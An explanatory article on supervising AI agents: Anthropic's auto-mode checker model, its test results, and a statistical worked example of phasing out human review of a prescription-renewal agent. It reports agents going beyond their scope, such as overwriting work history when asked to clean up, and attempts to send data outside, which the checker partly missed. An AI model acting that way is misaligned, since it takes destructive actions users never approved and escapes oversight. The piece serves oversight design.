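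Some of this supervision begins before the agent does anything. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers had more supervising to do when agents departed from the intended goals, constraints or scope. It recommends tools that help people notice missing requirements in a plan and keep the plan in view while the agent works. A clear plan would have helped with "my job", though nobody can write down every action an agent should avoid.

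Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. In its auto mode, an agent can read files and edit those in its own project without approval, because the user can reverse the edits. A separate AI model checks riskier actions. It receives the user's request and the agent's planned action, but not the agent's explanation, so that the explanation cannot lead it to a bad decision. If this model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

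Anthropic tested the checker, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, now an older model.

| Test | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases of agents going too far | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 percent figure matters most, but it is uncertain. It represents 9 of 52 cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The test also includes only cases that somebody had noticed, and unnoticed cases may be harder to detect.

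In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. People can make the same error, but users at least know what they meant.

The checker is a clear improvement for a user who approves requests without reading them, since that user catches none of these actions. It could be worse for someone who reads every request carefully and might catch more than 83 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. An outside test would be useful, because Anthropic was testing its own product and published no figures for how often its agents overstep.

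### Withdrawing review in steps

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer look at. The company they studied shifted to automated review largely in response to work pressure. A planned withdrawal of human review would base each step on evidence.

Suppose a hospital has an agent that renews repeat prescriptions. At first a doctor approves every renewal. Once the agent has a good record, the doctor checks renewals only after they have gone out, and later only a sample of them. The hospital has to decide how long each step should last.

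A short record without errors is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/*n*. After 250 correct renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or 240 errors a year in 20,000 renewals. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the hospital would need about 3,000 correct renewals in a row.

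The value of the record also depends on how carefully doctors review the renewals. If they notice only half of the agent's errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent after 250 renewals without a detected error. If they approve everything without looking, the record is no evidence of the agent's accuracy. The hospital should therefore plant some wrong renewals during the first step to measure how many the doctors catch, and stop them before they reach patients.

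Sampling finds problems more slowly than full review. If 0.5 percent of renewals are wrong and a doctor checks one in twenty, she will on average find the first error after about 4,000 renewals, when the agent has made about 20 errors. If she checks one in five, she will find it after about 1,000 renewals and five errors. The hospital could keep full review for drugs where a wrong dose is dangerous and sample the rest, so that the doctor spends her time where it prevents the most harm.

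The hospital also needs a rule that returns a group of drugs to full review after one serious error or when a new version of the agent is introduced. It has to keep enough doctors free to do those reviews, because it can't resume them if the doctors' time has already been given to other work.
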